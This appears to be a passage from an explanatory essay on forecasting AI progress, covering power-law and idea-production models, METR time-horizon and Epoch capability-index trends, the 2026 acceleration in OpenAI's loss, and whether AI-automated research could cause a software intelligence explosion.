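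A trend over time shows only the product κ × g. If capability doubles every year, κ could be 0.5 with the input quadrupling annually, or 0.25 with the input growing sixteenfold. If input growth then drops to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time becomes 3.4 years in the first case and 6.8 in the second. A forecaster who expects input growth to slow needs to know κ separately.

If better methods multiply capability by a factor that grows at rate m, the total growth rate is m + κg. One invention moves the line up without making it steeper, so only a steady supply of inventions adds to the slope. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this supply by training small models with the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold.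 If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The study's largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than leading models use, so the rate for those models could be quite different.

### Why exponential growth may be the default

Daniel Eth, who studies the pace of AI progress, argues that if a technology is improving at all, we should expect it to improve exponentially. He observes that output is often a power law in input, as with the price of solar panels and the loss of language models. He then argues that inputs to AI grow exponentially, because chips get cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, progress attracts more money and researchers, and developers plan each large training run as a multiple of the last. Eth is less sure about the money and researchers, which could have grown in some other pattern, so he relies on the fact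 that both have grown roughly exponentially so far.

This is a good explanation of why straight lines on semi-logarithmic graphs are so common. But inputs grow for economic reasons, and part of that growth must end. If spending on AI were 1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would exceed the whole economy in less than seven years. After that, inputs could grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands. Growth would still be exponential by default, but much slower, and a forecaster would need to know when the slowdown comes.

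The power law between input and output isn't guaranteed either. Muth's search model produces one only for some distributions of cost. If capability instead rises with the logarithm of the input, exponential growth in the input produces only linear growth in capability.

Whether growth is linear or exponential sometimes depends only on the units. On a capability index that uses a logistic curve, a fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by a fixed factor. An index that rises by the same number of points every year therefore implies exponential growth in those odds.

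### Ideas that get harder to find

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply similar reasoning to research. They ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of improving AI software, including algorithms, training methods and data. The answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

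They justify a constant r with two assumptions. Each new idea improves the software by some percentage, and ideas get harder to find as the software gets better. In the form that economists use, with R for research effort per year:

growth rate of A = θ × R × A^(−β)

The constant θ is the productivity of research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant staff would produce a constant growth rate for ever. For any larger β, the power law follows in four steps:

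1. The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, so dA/dt = θ × R × A^(1−β).
2. Moving all the terms in A to the left gives A^(β−1) × dA = θ × R × dt.
3. Integrating gives A^β = A₀^β + β × θ × S, where S is all the research since the start.
4. Therefore A = A₀ × (1 + S/S₀)^(1/β), with S₀ = A₀^β/(β × θ).

Once S is much larger than S₀, capability is a power law in cumulative research, and r = 1/β. This is the formula derived earlier from additive information and proportional progress, with 1/A replacing excess error, S₀ replacing prior experience and 1/β replacing α.

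It also shares that derivation's weakness, because the factor A^(−β) puts a power law into the equation by choice. Using this factor means assuming that each idea takes a fixed percentage more work than the one before. With β = 0.5 and ideas that each add 10% to capability, each idea takes about 5% more work than the last. If the extra work were a fixed number of hours instead, capability would eventually grow faster than any power of S.

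The best-known measurement of β comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. By their definition, research productivity therefore fell 18-fold. But research effort doubled only 4.2 times in those 43 years, while density doubled about 21 times. This implies an r of about 5 and a β of about 0.19, so returns to research can still be high in a field where ideas have become much harder to find.

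Critics object that Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of transistor density as the same quantity of ideas, whether it adds 2,300 transistors, as it would have for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, or two billion. Someone who counted transistors added per researcher would instead conclude that research had become tens of thousands of times more productive. Other objections concern the measure of research effort, because chip companies also do research to make chips faster or less power-hungry, and larger teams may duplicate each other's work. If duplication means that 18 times as many researchers do only 9 times as much useful work, it accounts for a factor of 2 in the measured decline in productivity, and harder ideas account for the remaining factor of 9.

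What we call an idea doesn't affect a forecast of density, since r is just the ratio of two measured growth rates. But duplication matters if the research force changes. A million copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work far more than a million people would, in which case an r estimated from human teams would be too high.

When inputs stop growing, progress slows more gradually if it depends on cumulative input than if it depends on current input. Suppose that research effort has doubled every year for a long time and then stays level. The total done so far keeps growing, so the growth rate of capability falls gradually, taking about 1.4 years to halve. By contrast, a model's pretraining loss depends on the computation spent on that model. If developers stopped increasing that computation, this source of improvement would stop with the next model.

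### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability over time with the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Oliver Sourbut, a researcher on AI risk, has proposed a mechanism for its growth. He treats a longer task as a longer string of subtasks, any of which can ruin it, like the 10-step and 100-step tasks in the previous section. If a model fails each subtask with probability h, its chance of completing all k of them falls to one half at:

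k = ln 2/(−ln(1 − h)) ≈ 0.69/h

Halving h from 2% to 1% roughly doubles the horizon, from about 34 subtasks to about 69. So if the horizon grows exponentially, the failure rate must shrink exponentially. Sourbut's best guess is that h falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, D, and that developers have increased D exponentially. If h is proportional to D^(−a), the horizon grows as D^a.

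Sourbut compares this to replacing a trend in time with Wright's law. The advantage is that forecasters can track the quantity the forecast depends on. He suggests that practice data for reinforcement learning has recently grown perhaps tenfold a year, and that this growth could slow to about fourfold and eventually to the 1.5-fold a year that better hardware allows. If horizons have also grown tenfold a year, a is 1, and their doubling time would lengthen from about 3.6 months to 6 and finally to about 20. The model also predicts slower progress in fields where practice data is hard to collect, such as medical discovery, than in programming. Sourbut acknowledges that it doesn't account for the gains AI models make by reasoning longer before they answer.

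So far, the trend has sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months, but about every 3.5 months for more recent models. The change is visible in METR's estimates for individual models, which Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, has collected.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 |
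| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 |

The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.9 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which by itself allows a doubling time between 2.3 and 7.6 months for the second period. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but had become harder to measure.

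The slope is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

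Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could therefore have seemed to grow quickly while the best models were in that easier range. But the best models left that range at about the end of 2024, and the horizon then grew faster, which makes the later acceleration more impressive.

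### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found a similar change in its capability index. It kept only the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at a point. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for this ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break covers 17 months. Two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra constants. But Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

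The input that changed was probably training and computation after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and spend more computation on each answer. In Epoch AI's later data, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best models without reasoning by 6. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML set of machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting. A general improvement in models would probably have raised all the measures.

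A new input can grow very fast while it is small. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's computation, the developer can increase it a hundredfold just by matching what it spends on pretraining. After that, the two can grow only as fast as total computation. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the recent acceleration may be a one-time gain of this kind, which would leave the long-run trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. A year of progress at double speed puts the trend one year ahead, and it stays one year ahead after progress returns to its old speed.

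Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 116-fold, compared with about 11-fold for one that doubles every 7 months. The index has not yet returned to its old pace. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's table rose by 7.4 points, or about 15 a year. Either the one-time gain lasted longer than predicted in the comment, or some other input had begun to grow faster.

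### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining is one candidate. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague fitted two joined lines to the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

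If the power law for pretraining did not change, and the excess loss was about the same just before and after the break, the exponential growth rate of effective computation (which counts better methods and data as if they were extra computation) must have risen 7.1-fold. Whether that is plausible depends heavily on the earlier rate. Growth of fourfold a year would have had to rise to about 19,000-fold a year, which is absurd, while growth of 1.3-fold a year would have had to rise only to about 6.4-fold, which is quite ordinary.

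Some evidence suggests that the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw attributes the break to publicly known events. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once. In gw's account, OpenAI could then use its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

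Anthropic's losses fit that explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that they also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's were nearly flat. A delay followed by a rush would produce this pattern. Toby Ord suggests that the shape of OpenAI's graph may instead be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, because OpenAI's test set is small.

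If OpenAI was catching up, the steep line is a poor basis for forecasting the next few years. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.69, and GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. OpenAI would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent pace, almost a year and a half at the average pace since GPT-3.5 (roughly 0.05 a year), and more than three years at the pace before 2026.

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor one that METR maintains shows a matching upward bend in early 2026, although METR would expect a model's loss to be related to its intelligence. A research note by three METR staff, which had less review than METR's usual reports, suggests a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and both indexes let them use many. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly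 at using those tokens while the loss was flat, and afterwards more through pretraining.

This is plausible, and fits the large gain in scores from GPT-4o to o3 at almost constant loss. It also means that the index may have followed a straight line because one source of growth strengthened as another weakened. The power laws don't ensure that these changes coincide. The line would steepen if both sources grew quickly and flatten if both slowed.

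### When AI does the research

Progress may also be faster because AI has started to speed up AI research. METR examined this with unusual access to the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

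The cause is much less certain than the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, gives a strong reason for doubt. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company's scores have clearly accelerated twice. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore reflect the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

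If a one-time change of method caused the breaks, the line after each break should be straight. If AI-run research is the cause, the line should keep changing slope, because each improvement changes the amount or quality of the next round of research. The data are sparse, but nostalgebraist thinks both companies' lines look roughly straight after their breaks.

The idea equation shows how. Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that research effort is proportional to capability. Replacing R with a constant times A gives:

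growth rate of A ∝ A^(1−β)

If β is below 1, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as capability rises. If β is above 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in all three cases.

| r | Time for successive doublings (months) | Doublings after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 6 |
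| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | about 2.4 |

A straight-line forecast is right only if r is exactly 1. With r = 2, the doubling times add up to 41 months, after which the equation gives infinite capability, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow progress before then. With r = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. But progress could still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson expect that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and a sudden tenfold rise in effective research effort would raise the growth rate tenfold, whatever r was.

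Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. For example, they cite an estimate that the computation needed to run an image-recognition model of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. But computing power for experiments also grew, which weakens this argument. Suppose software doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. If researchers are the only input, r is 1.5. If experiments matter as much as researchers and the computation for them doubles every 6 months, the combined input grows by 1.33 doublings a year and r is only 0.75. On fixed hardware, the experimental half of that input would also stop growing. Eth and Davidson treat limited computation and the months needed to train each new model as the main obstacles, but they think developers could plausibly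 work around both.

Fixed hardware would also matter if new algorithms work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Part of what looks like software progress would then come from larger training runs, and would disappear if the runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on estimates of r is small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, and the scale of their runs hardly changes in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

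Feedback would be hard to recognise at first. Even with r = 2, the second doubling would come only three and a half months sooner than on a straight line. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, from 1.3-fold to threefold, is far too wide to reveal a difference that small.
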